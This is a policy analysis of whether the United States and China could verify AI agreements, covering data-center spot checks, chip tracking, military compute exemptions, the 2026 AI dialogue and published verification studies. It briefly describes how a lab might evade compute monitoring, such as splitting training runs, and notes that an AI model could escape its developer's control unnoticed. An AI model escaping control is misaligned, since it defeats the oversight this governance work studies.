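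Other industries have been less willing to accept inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the biological weapons ban because they feared losing trade secrets. It suggests that inspectors visit only the largest AI clusters, and perhaps open only randomly chosen racks, to check for tampering with the remote monitoring.

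Such spot checks could work well. A cluster of 20,000 chips might have 2,500 servers. If someone had altered 1 percent of those servers, inspectors who opened 300 at random would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one altered server.

An AI data center may hold secrets from more organizations than a chemical factory does, including the operator, the chip designer, the model's developer and thousands of customers. A verifier might ask the operator to keep data for later checks, and Baker and colleagues mention medical records and classified intelligence as examples of what that data might include. Some AI companies let customers choose to have nothing stored, so keeping their data for verification could create a new risk. Baker and colleagues suggest exempting small customers and letting large ones keep their own records. But small customers might not notice if their answers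 came from a smaller model than the operator had declared, and the operator could then hide the computing power it saved.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Baker compares AI with nuclear arms control in an appendix to the 2023 paper. In both fields, violators can use civilian equipment to break the rules, compliant sites contain secrets, and limits may bind companies as well as governments. An agreement in either field could have two members or many. Inspectors would have to catch violators that have a state's resources, and they could start from an inventory of uranium or chips.

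Some of the differences Baker lists favor AI verification, and others count against it. The supply of advanced chips is more concentrated than the supply of uranium, which should make chips easier to track. But nuclear inspectors never had to judge what someone had done with a computer, so their experience offers no ready method for doing so. Governments also negotiated nuclear inspections after seeing what the weapons could do, while some dangers of AI were still speculative when Baker wrote.

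The appendix leaves open how much inspection an AI agreement would require. Baker roughly estimated that the direct cost of inspecting the largest AI data centers would be below or close to that of civil nuclear inspections. Two years later, Harack and colleagues judged that inspectors could not frequently examine every AI chip in the world, because there were already millions. They would send inspectors when a site joined the system, after repairs, and for occasional surprise checks. The two assessments are compatible if sampling and automatic monitoring cover the time between visits.

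Inspectors might also need more secret information to monitor AI than to monitor nuclear sites. Nuclear inspectors have done their work without learning most of the valuable research behind missiles and centrifuges. It is much less clear that anyone could check a training run without using its model, data and code, even if only a machine saw them.

Harack and colleagues give several reasons why AI is unusually difficult to verify. Any suitable chip can do a given calculation, so a state would have to show that none of its chips did a forbidden one. A developer might also split a large run into a thousand small jobs, so inspectors could not ignore small jobs. Random checks of these jobs could expose the splitting.

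The equipment also makes verification harder. A claim about what a computer did is usually only as reliable as the computer's hardware and software, which vary among suppliers and change quickly. INF inspectors had an easier task because they could learn the dimensions of a few missile types and use them for years.

The same report gives reasons for hope. Someone can write a cyberweapon on ordinary equipment worth a few hundred dollars, whereas training even a moderately important AI model cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. That spending leaves buildings and supply chains to monitor, so AI is probably harder to verify than missiles but much easier than cyberweapons.

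### Whether data centers are less sensitive than sites already opened

Harack and colleagues argue that an inspector who walks through a data center will learn little of value. With human senses alone, the inspector could see the building's layout, the hardware and its connections, which is what the inspector would be there to check. A visitor can learn more from a glance at an advanced weapon or a piece of industrial machinery. The United States and the Soviet Union still agreed on rules that let inspectors near their missiles, so it should be easier to agree on rules for inspecting data centers.

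This argument is convincing for visits that only count chips, but inspectors would pass cabling and cooling that could interest a rival. Covering equipment and escorting inspectors could reduce this risk, much as they did at missile bases.

The opposite argument is that AI data centers are more sensitive. To check how an operator used its chips, inspectors could need evidence that includes the model's weights, which a thief could use at once. On a shared cluster, the evidence they need might also expose intelligence or military work. At a missile base, by contrast, inspectors can count warheads without handling anything that would let them build one.

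The choice between these arguments depends largely on two of the table's criteria: whether counting is enough to verify compliance, and whether the evidence includes a secret that someone could copy. A commercial data center is probably less sensitive than a missile base if an agreement limits only the number of chips. If the agreement limits training, the data center is more like a warhead plant, because the measurement needed to verify compliance can also reveal the design. Washington and Moscow opened their missile bases to each other, but they never adopted the detector that their scientists had developed for warhead material.

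The other criteria matter less to this choice. Civil nuclear inspections show that states can declare important sites, protect company secrets and check dual-use equipment. Sabotage is a serious concern mainly when verification requires devices on the network, because an escorted inspector counting racks has far fewer opportunities to cause damage.

Governments may still accept more exposure if they are worried enough. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) expect states to allow openness roughly in proportion to the risks they perceive. But the same worry could make a state guard its own models more closely.

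### What separating military from civilian clusters would change

Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI hardware away from weapons and other sensitive equipment. Scher and Thiergart would also keep AI data centers apart from ordinary computing. Inspectors could then visit without passing anything unrelated to the agreement. The rocket factory at Magna similarly put a double fence around the one plant that Soviet monitors could watch.

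Separating intelligence and military work from commercial work would help most with shared clusters. If a commercial data center did no intelligence or military work, its records could reveal company secrets but fewer state secrets. The inspected government would have less reason to refuse inspections, and civil nuclear inspections would be a closer precedent.

The main drawback of separating military from civilian computing is that it would make military clusters easier to identify. A rival that knew which data centers were civilian could concentrate its spies on the rest. States would also have to plan for separation early, because moving military work out of a shared data center requires spare chips elsewhere.

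If the agreement exempted military clusters altogether, a state could train forbidden models there. Harack and colleagues suggest allowing a limited number of exemptions at first and perhaps tightening the limit over time. The right limit depends on the size of the training runs the agreement forbids. At the rate assumed earlier, an exempt cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete slightly more than one run of 10^25 operations a year, while one with 20,000 could complete about 25. A rival could also use the size of the exemptions to estimate how much compute the military was using.

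One way around this is to restrict what exempt clusters can do. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could answer users' questions, because text takes up little data, but it would be too slow to take part efficiently in a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange updates to the model. Inspectors could again learn much of what they need from the hardware, by checking the cables and monitoring the connections without seeing any code. The military would still have to admit the inspectors, and better methods of training over slow connections would weaken the restriction.

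Military and civilian data centers could hold the same secrets even if they were in separate buildings. Scher and Thiergart see promise in keeping a model's weights at a few closely monitored sites, which would make theft harder and help a verifier know where the model is running. A military that used a commercial model in its own cluster would need another copy outside those sites. Anyone who stole the weights from the civilian data center would also have the military's model.

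## What the three governments now say and do about AI monitoring

In 2026 President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed that their governments would discuss AI risks and warn each other of serious AI incidents. According to American officials, they also agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions. The passages on AI that the two governments published do not mention verification, and they set no limits on compute for inspectors to check.

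### The dialogue and the incident channel

The May summit between Trump and Xi produced only an agreement to hold talks on AI. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed the plan and called the two countries the leading AI powers. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists at Stanford University, described the potential of such channels as uncertain.

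On 20 September, four days before Xi came to the White House, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent said that moving "from opaque to more transparency" was very important, but he presented the idea as a communication channel, not a treaty. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips, the subject China had most consistently wanted to reopen.

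China accepted within a week. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced the dialogue and the channel at the end of Xi's visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence," the Trump administration's name for AI. Stan points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that the American version does not define an incident.

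An incident channel requires less of a government than a declaration does. Each side decides for itself whether to report an incident, and the announced terms give the other side no right to ask questions or visit. The nearest precedent is China's agreement with Russia to give notice of missile launches. But satellites can usually detect an unannounced launch, whereas an AI model could escape its developer's control inside a company's network without any foreign government noticing. A lack of reports would therefore be weak evidence that no incident had occurred.

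The talks may also be fragile because of their setting. China's Commerce Ministry said the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). The trade truce the leaders extended in September was due to last only two more months. China could suspend the AI talks over tariffs or chips, as it suspended the nuclear talks over Taiwan in 2024.

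ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing research group, saw an effort to make stability depend less on the two presidents' personal relationship. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) acknowledge that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but think regular conversation is worth establishing before a crisis. Regular talks might help later negotiators, although weak arms control arrangements have not reliably grown into strong ones.

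### Human control of military AI

Before the November summit, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command. *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, a ChinaTechNews report of his speech (2026), adds that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

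After the summit, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be allowed to carry out major military actions autonomously. He told CNBC that competition between the two countries would not affect this understanding, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordinating against AI safety risks and keeping AI under human control, but the article does not report an agreement about military decisions. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that more than a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

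This would be extremely hard to verify. An inspector could watch an officer approve a strike in an exercise, but the army could remove that step from the software the next day. Xi and President Biden made a narrower promise in November 2024, also without verification, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The table compares what each government could learn about the other's compliance with these commitments, without inspectors or monitoring devices.

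| Commitment | When the governments discussed it | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks | May and September | Whether officials attend and answer questions |
| Reporting serious incidents | September | Whether a report arrives, but not whether incidents went unreported |
| Sharing ways to test models | November, as an American expectation | What methods the other side describes, but not whether its developers use them |
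| Human involvement in major military actions | November, by the American account | Almost nothing |

### American opposition to global control

In a warning attached to the September announcement, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected what he called a globalist scheme of control. Stan adds that the United States had asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

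Trump's statements on AI rules in November were mixed. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his warning that rules could hamper innovation with Xi's appeal for human control.

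None of this rules out inspections agreed between two governments. New START had no international agency, so American officials who dislike global institutions could still sign a similar treaty with China. Trump's opposition to strong regulation is the more serious obstacle, because a government that does not want limits on its own developers has little reason to negotiate a way of checking compliance.

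Washington also treats its best models as security assets. In June 2026 the administration moved to block non-US residents from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company temporarily cut off access worldwide. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026) presents this as an example of American dominance. It also suggests that American security agencies might resist a proposal to let Chinese inspectors near the computers that hold those models, since access to a model's weights exposes much more than using the model through a website.

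### Outside auditors for American companies

The United States has moved further toward outside checks at home. On 29 September 2026, Trump and American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In early December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The government's minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month after that deadline, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

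The accord could still be useful practice, much as mock inspections were before the United States joined the chemical weapons ban. AI auditors will face some of the same questions, such as whether they can copy records or examine a model's weights, and the answers could later help in writing managed access rules.

But an American company that hires an auditor can check the auditor's staff, sue the firm if it leaks secrets and replace it when the contract ends. The company would have none of these protections against a Chinese inspection team, which would work for a rival government. The accord is therefore evidence that leading companies will accept some outside scrutiny, but it gives little indication of whether Washington would let Beijing take part.

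### China's case for equal standing

Chinese officials speak more favorably about international rules. In July 2026 China submitted a position paper to a UN meeting on digital security. According to Tao and Sun, the paper defends each country's right to choose its own path in AI and opposes technological monopolies and "exclusive arrangements." It also calls for a global standard and system for testing the cybersecurity risks of large AI models. The same month, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai.

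China kept this position after agreeing to the bilateral dialogue. Its Foreign Ministry said the United Nations should remain the main channel for AI governance, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). At the White House, Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026).

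In September, China's minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that Beijing nevertheless dismissed American calls for a slowdown. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just published an essay describing AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. A Foreign Ministry spokesman answered on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, interprets the Chinese position as a demand for an equal say when countries set standards.

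Beijing was objecting to a slowdown and to an argument that cast China as the danger, not refusing inspectors. Trump did not want a slowdown either. Still, if China will not accept limits on development, an agreement that would need the most intrusive monitoring is unlikely.

The US and China are closest to agreement on testing models. Bessent wanted to exchange testing methods, and China wants a global standard. But a standard only specifies what to measure. Someone would still have to test each developer's real model, and the two governments disagree about whether an international body should have any role in that. China also risks little by preferring the UN while Washington opposes global regulation, much as it risks little by supporting biological weapons inspections.

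### Tracking exported chips

The United States has done the most on forms of monitoring that would not apply to itself. American export controls restrict which chips China can buy, but smugglers evade them. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. As introduced, the act gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that exported advanced chips have a way to verify their location. Sellers would also have to report credible signs that a chip had gone to an unauthorized place. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern."

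China objected almost at once. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to stay within American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and American AI experts' claims that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. It asked for documents but published no technical evidence of such functions in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers.

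Location checks can also be voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country a customer's chips were in. A customer who had smuggled the chips would have no reason to install it.

Even a reliable location check would miss a Chinese company that rented chips abroad, because the chips would be where their owner said they were. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that rent out computing power. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that remote access "has been curtailed." Enforcing such a rule requires knowing who is using a chip as well as where it is, and that is closer to the monitoring an AI agreement would need.

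### Why this is weak evidence about mutual monitoring

China's reaction to tracking does not show how it would respond to an agreement that applied equally to both countries. Under the American plans, the United States would learn where Chinese customers kept their chips, while China would learn nothing about American customers' chips. Every time a great power accepted intrusive inspection, the terms formally exposed all parties equally. Given that record, we would expect China to refuse one-sided tracking even if it were open to a reciprocal system.

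The equipment also differs. New START let the host examine an inspector's radiation detectors before they came near a missile. An American company would design the tracking function in an exported chip and might control the keys and servers it relied on, so China would have to trust that the function reported only the chip's location. In a mutual system, both sides could inspect the hardware and agree on what it sent.

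The alleged shutdown function makes the Nvidia case even harder to interpret, because the regulator raised it together with location reporting and its summons does not show which worried it more. A device that reports a chip's location can expose a secret, but one that can turn the chip off gives whoever controls it power over the data center. A government could accept location reporting in a treaty and still reasonably refuse a shutdown function.

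Beijing may also have had a commercial reason to make Nvidia's chips look unsafe, since doubts about American hardware help Chinese chipmakers win customers. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it could buy under license, as it tried to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind.

American support for tracking chips is equally weak evidence that Washington would reveal where its own are. It shows only that Washington wants to know where other countries keep theirs. In 1987 Washington gave up its demand for visits to suspected missile sites once it had to consider admitting Soviet inspectors in return. Congress has not faced that choice with chips, because an export rule does not give anyone access to American data centers.

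### How tracking could still harden attitudes

Location attestation may be less acceptable to China if China first encounters it as a tool for enforcing sanctions. Chinese security officials have already described tracking in chips as a threat, so they would find it awkward to approve a similar function later, even under different rules. The CIA's penetration of UN inspection teams in Iraq probably made inspections less acceptable to Saddam Hussein in a similar way.

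Tracking could also reduce the number of chips an agreement can easily cover. In July 2026, Asia Times described a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American controls would push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency. If buyers switch to Chinese chips, American suppliers can't help count those chips or build location checks into them. Verifiers would need access to Chinese factories and cooperation from Chinese designers, which Beijing could refuse.

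By 1972 the Soviet Union had accepted satellite photography, which it once called espionage. It had its own satellites by then, so the ABM Treaty's promise of non-interference protected them as well as American ones. Chip tracking offers China no similar benefit, because American data centers do not depend on Chinese AI chips. China could get an equivalent benefit only if the United States agreed to provide information about its own chips, or if both sides used monitoring devices that worked with chips from any manufacturer.

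### Russia's position

Russia attended the November meetings. Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, reported beforehand that Trump wanted to discuss nuclear weapons and the war in Ukraine when the three presidents met. But Russia owns little of the world's advanced compute. In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's known AI clusters and China about 15 percent, leaving roughly a tenth for Russia and every other country combined. Western export controls have restricted Russia's access to advanced chips since 2022. In February 2024 Putin told parliament that Russia needed to increase its total supercomputing power at least tenfold by 2030.

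Russia, like China, endorsed a July 2025 BRICS statement that put the United Nations at the center of AI governance and stressed national sovereignty. Putin has called foreign domination of AI in Russia unacceptable. Russia argues that existing international law is enough to govern autonomous weapons, and in December 2024 it was one of three states to vote against a UN resolution on them, which 166 states supported. These positions concern rules and institutions, so they are little direct evidence of whether Russia would allow access to its data centers.

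The United States and China could begin without Russia because its share of the world's AI chips is small, but they could not ignore it indefinitely. Ten thousand H100s could perform 10^25 operations in a month, and they amount to about 0.05 percent of the world's leading AI chips as counted by Epoch AI. A country far too weak in AI to compete with the leaders could therefore still break a limit of 10^25 operations, or rent its chips to someone who wanted to. Russia's participation would matter less under a much higher limit.

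## What published studies say about whether governments would accept it

Published studies cover how AI monitoring could work in much more detail than whether Washington or Beijing would allow it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, for instance, rates the technology for data center inspections as deployable now, but neither government has agreed to admit inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may block an agreement before technical limits do, but they analyze only the technical limits. They also leave out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

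### How the studies reached their conclusions

In 2023, Baker compared AI with three kinds of nuclear treaty, using treaty texts, a textbook, histories of the negotiations and the recollections of Rose Gottemoeller. Baker counted an obstacle as manageable if governments had once adopted a nuclear verification system that faced a similar or worse one, and the system had worked. By this test, the foreseeable obstacles to checking very large training runs would be manageable if engineers first developed affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and governments set up a limited first system that they could strengthen later. Baker called this "qualified optimism" and did not study other reasons why talks might fail.

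This conclusion is based on what governments have accepted, but the test is lenient because it considers each obstacle separately. An AI agreement might require several concessions at once from governments that have not yet made any of them for AI.

Baker's history also shows that governments judge verification on more than technical grounds. Gottemoeller recalled that New START included an exchange of missile test data because some senators were determined to have it, although the treaty no longer needed one. States repeatedly objected to IAEA proposals that would have required new national laws. But governments have tolerated considerable unresolved doubt. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear material or activity in 60 of the 132 states with both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol.

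In 2024, Wasil and colleagues reviewed the literature and informally interviewed AI governance specialists. They sorted ten verification methods by whose cooperation each needs. Five, including satellite images and customs records, need none from the suspected state. Three require it to admit inspectors, and two require chipmaking countries to agree on rules for chip design. The researchers expect a government's willingness to accept intrusive methods to depend on international tension, how much it worries about advanced AI and which risks worry it most, but they do not estimate how much each factor matters.

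Drawing on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three use technology: security features in chips, network taps and sensors. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. A complete version of any layer could verify compliance alone, so a government that refused one might still accept another. But the three technical layers will probably remain open to evasion until research advances, and the other three depend on people who may be loyal to the violator.

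Harack and 26 co-authors drew on existing research and informal conversations across several disciplines for their Oxford-led report of 2025. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions: that developers could spread training across many small sites, that algorithms might improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work. The table gives their judgments on six example agreements.

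| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
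| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

In the first two rows, the political limit is that the state sharing knowledge or chips must consider the risk of misuse tolerable. The "yes" for data centers also depends on politics, because nobody will put in five years of serious effort unless governments or companies want the result. Harack and colleagues say that without political will, AI computing will remain largely unverifiable. Their forecast therefore covers what engineers could achieve with government support and doesn't address how likely that support is.

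The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Its 2024 study by Scher and Thiergart focused on technical methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's governing council.

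The draft would go much further than limiting the largest data centers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. At the rate assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and about five years to reach the upper one. Governments would also restrict some AI research and check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. The authors think thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. No US–Soviet or US–Russian missile treaty supervised scientists in this way.

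Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. The 12 authors include American, European and Chinese researchers. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that supports dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists, published the paper on 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen summit. The researchers draw on past cooperation between the two countries and look for ways to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

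The next table separates what the six studies concluded about the technology from what they concluded about consent.

| Study | Could monitoring work? | Would governments agree? | Basis for the view on consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker, 2023 | Probably, after preparation | Secrecy, cost and legal barriers would be manageable | Nuclear inspections that states accepted |
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | Yes, though no method is foolproof | It depends on tension and on fear of AI | General reasoning |
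| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Eventually | A grave threat could bring rivals together quickly | Responses to two past crises |
| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | For data centers, within about five years | Only with political will, though flexible terms would help | Bargaining theory and history |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Yes, if governments acted soon | Not yet, but they would if leaders understood the danger | The authors' belief |
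| Shih and colleagues, 2026 | It varies by method | Researchers still have to identify acceptable arrangements | Past US–Chinese cooperation |

None of these conclusions includes a probability that governments would consent. Most of the claims about consent are conditional, whereas the claims about technology draw on existing devices, experiments and earlier inspections. Harack and colleagues, for example, argue that states can bargain over so many details, such as the timing of checks and the size of exempt clusters, that some combination will probably suit everyone. That is plausible for governments that already want limits, but a government that wants none would reject every combination.

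### How much fear an agreement would need

Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, because even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate them.

In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, cited as evidence that experts take the danger seriously, 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. But the survey measured fear of AI, not support for inspections. A president could share these researchers' fears and still refuse to let a rival's inspectors into American data centers.

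Baker and colleagues suggest that governments might change their minds after a shock, such as a terrorist attack that used AI, a near miss or an experiment that clearly demonstrated a severe threat. They point out that even rival powers cooperated fairly quickly after the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Cuban case supports only part of their argument, because the partial test ban that followed required no inspectors. A similar shock over AI might produce an agreement that each side could check from outside, especially if better verification methods were not ready in time.

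Whether a government would accept monitoring also depends on what it fears. A government that mainly fears its rival's AI has a reason to race, while one that fears losing control of any advanced AI, including its own, has a reason to stop as long as its rival stops too. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Restraint would be rational only if each side were confident enough that the other was also constrained.

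An example with invented numbers shows how much confidence different governments might need. Each government scores four possible outcomes and chooses once between racing and holding back.

| Government | Both hold back | Only it races | Both race | Only its rival races | Confidence it needs that the rival is holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears advanced AI | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Fears advanced AI but expects to lead a race | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
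| Mainly wants to win | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No level is enough |

Let p be the probability the government assigns to its rival holding back. In the first row, holding back is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above one half. Better verification could raise this government's confidence above that level. It would not change the third government's choice, because that government prefers to race whatever its rival does.

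Repeated dealings could change the third government's choice. Harack and colleagues explain that rivals can sustain cooperation if they detect cheating quickly and expect many more dealings with each other, because a cheater would lose the benefits of future cooperation. But the prospect of that loss would be a weak deterrent if one successful violation could bring a lasting advantage. Verification would then have to catch the violation before the cheater gained that advantage.

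### Whether the leading country has a reason to join

Researchers at MIRI admit that the United States would lose its lead in AI under their proposed agreement. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Giving up such a short lead is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead of many years, but the short lead is also why Washington would not want to pause without China.

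Harack and colleagues suggest that the leading country might give up its advantage to avoid a war. A country that sees its rival approaching a decisive weapon may attack before the weapon is ready. They quote the strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a nation close to such a weapon might therefore have reason to renounce it, if it had any way to do so. Verification could make this possible by convincing the rival that the renunciation was real.

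This argument is theoretical, and the history in the same report is less encouraging. Harack and colleagues say that, on a pessimistic reading, no agreement has ever significantly restrained a strategically important military technology that had no substitute. The United States found it easier to give up biological weapons because it had nuclear ones. Harack and colleagues hope that AI may be different because the world has changed since governments faced those earlier technologies.

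Baker and colleagues give a commercial reason for accepting verification. If the United States could verify how foreign customers used American chips, it might replace some of its country-wide export bans with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more. China would have a stronger reason to accept this than one-sided tracking, because it would get chips in return. But the current talks exclude export controls on chips, so this exchange is not under discussion.

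Some of the companies that would have to admit inspectors seem open to at least preparing for an agreement. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Developing these tools is a much smaller commitment than opening a data center to a rival, but support from AI companies would weaken one likely source of opposition. The Center for American Progress, a Washington research group, urged the two presidents to use their September meeting to start gaining time for work on controlling AI.

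China would have its own doubts about a freeze. The MIRI draft gives China the equal standing its diplomats want. But if an agreement stopped new training while the United States was ahead, Chinese strategists could see it, like the test ban, as a way to lock in another country's lead.

### Whether an agreement could leave out military compute

Military compute could mean the chips inside a drone, a cluster that runs finished models for commanders, or a cluster that trains new models. Harack and colleagues consider detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons extremely hard to verify, for political as well as technical reasons. A limit on large training runs could exempt the chips in drones without weakening it much, because those chips are not suitable for such runs. Baker and colleagues study only computing that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, which would exclude many smaller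 military systems.

Leaving out military training clusters would create a much larger gap. Scher and colleagues want every data center capable of training superintelligence to be monitored. Under their limit of 10^24 operations, an exempt cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run every 29 days. Their agreement therefore could not allow a large military exemption, even though a military might not accept the agreement without one.

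Harack and colleagues designed their methods to work even if a treaty covered secret military computing. They want researchers to explore, for example, putting a data center in a container that a military could move to an undisclosed place. Monitoring equipment would check the chips inside without revealing exactly where they were. This could reduce the fear that a rival would use a list of clusters to choose targets. A military might still worry that the equipment would reveal what the chips were doing, or that a rival would locate them anyway.

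An agreement could also allow temporary exemptions from verification. Baker notes that START I let either side suspend almost all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis to protect them from attack. The parties expected such dispersals to be rare, but the treaty did not limit their number or length. A similar rule in an AI agreement would let a military close its clusters to inspectors when it felt most threatened.

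The risk would depend on how long the clusters stayed closed to inspectors, since a large cluster could finish a forbidden training run within a month. A government could also abuse the rule, as US officials thought Russia did in 2022 with New START's exemption clause.

The evidence on what governments accept, including START I's rule on dispersals and the American national security exclusion in nuclear safeguards, favors some kind of exemption for military clusters. The argument for covering every military cluster is based on what a very low training limit would require, not on any sign that the American or Chinese military would agree.

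### What Chinese scholars propose

Some Chinese scholars publicly support verification, at least in forms that would protect secrets. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, written for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Dong favors rigorous testing before a model's release and tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. She argues that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data, and that developers should not be the only ones holding the records.

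This is close to the privacy-preserving verification that Baker and Harack's group recommend. The idea is therefore not exclusively Western, but proposing outside testing does not mean offering to admit American inspectors. Dong's article appeared in English, so she may have written it partly for foreign readers.

A 2026 commentary from Tsinghua CISS describes encouraging signs that the United States and China are beginning to agree that AI safety and security are important. It cites AI laboratory leaders in both countries, who have begun to speak more openly about preparing for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most mental work. This supports the MIRI authors' hope that concern will spread. But company leaders do not control their countries' security policies, and in September Beijing rejected American calls for a slowdown.

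If Beijing signed an agreement, Chinese regulators would have to carry it out. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of one treaty proposal from China's perspective, warns that these regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to uphold national law consistently, let alone enforce a treaty. It gives civil nuclear power as a more hopeful example, where IAEA inspectors work in China alongside two national agencies. Both agencies are inside ministries led by the Communist Party, but the arrangement has still provided technical checks on compliance.

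The nuclear example suggests that verification requires someone outside the Chinese government to check the results, but not a fully independent Chinese regulator. The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes a similar point about all countries. It notes that American, European and Chinese rules or initiatives already require AI developers to report some information, but that this reporting does not replace external verification.

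### Skeptics and forecasts

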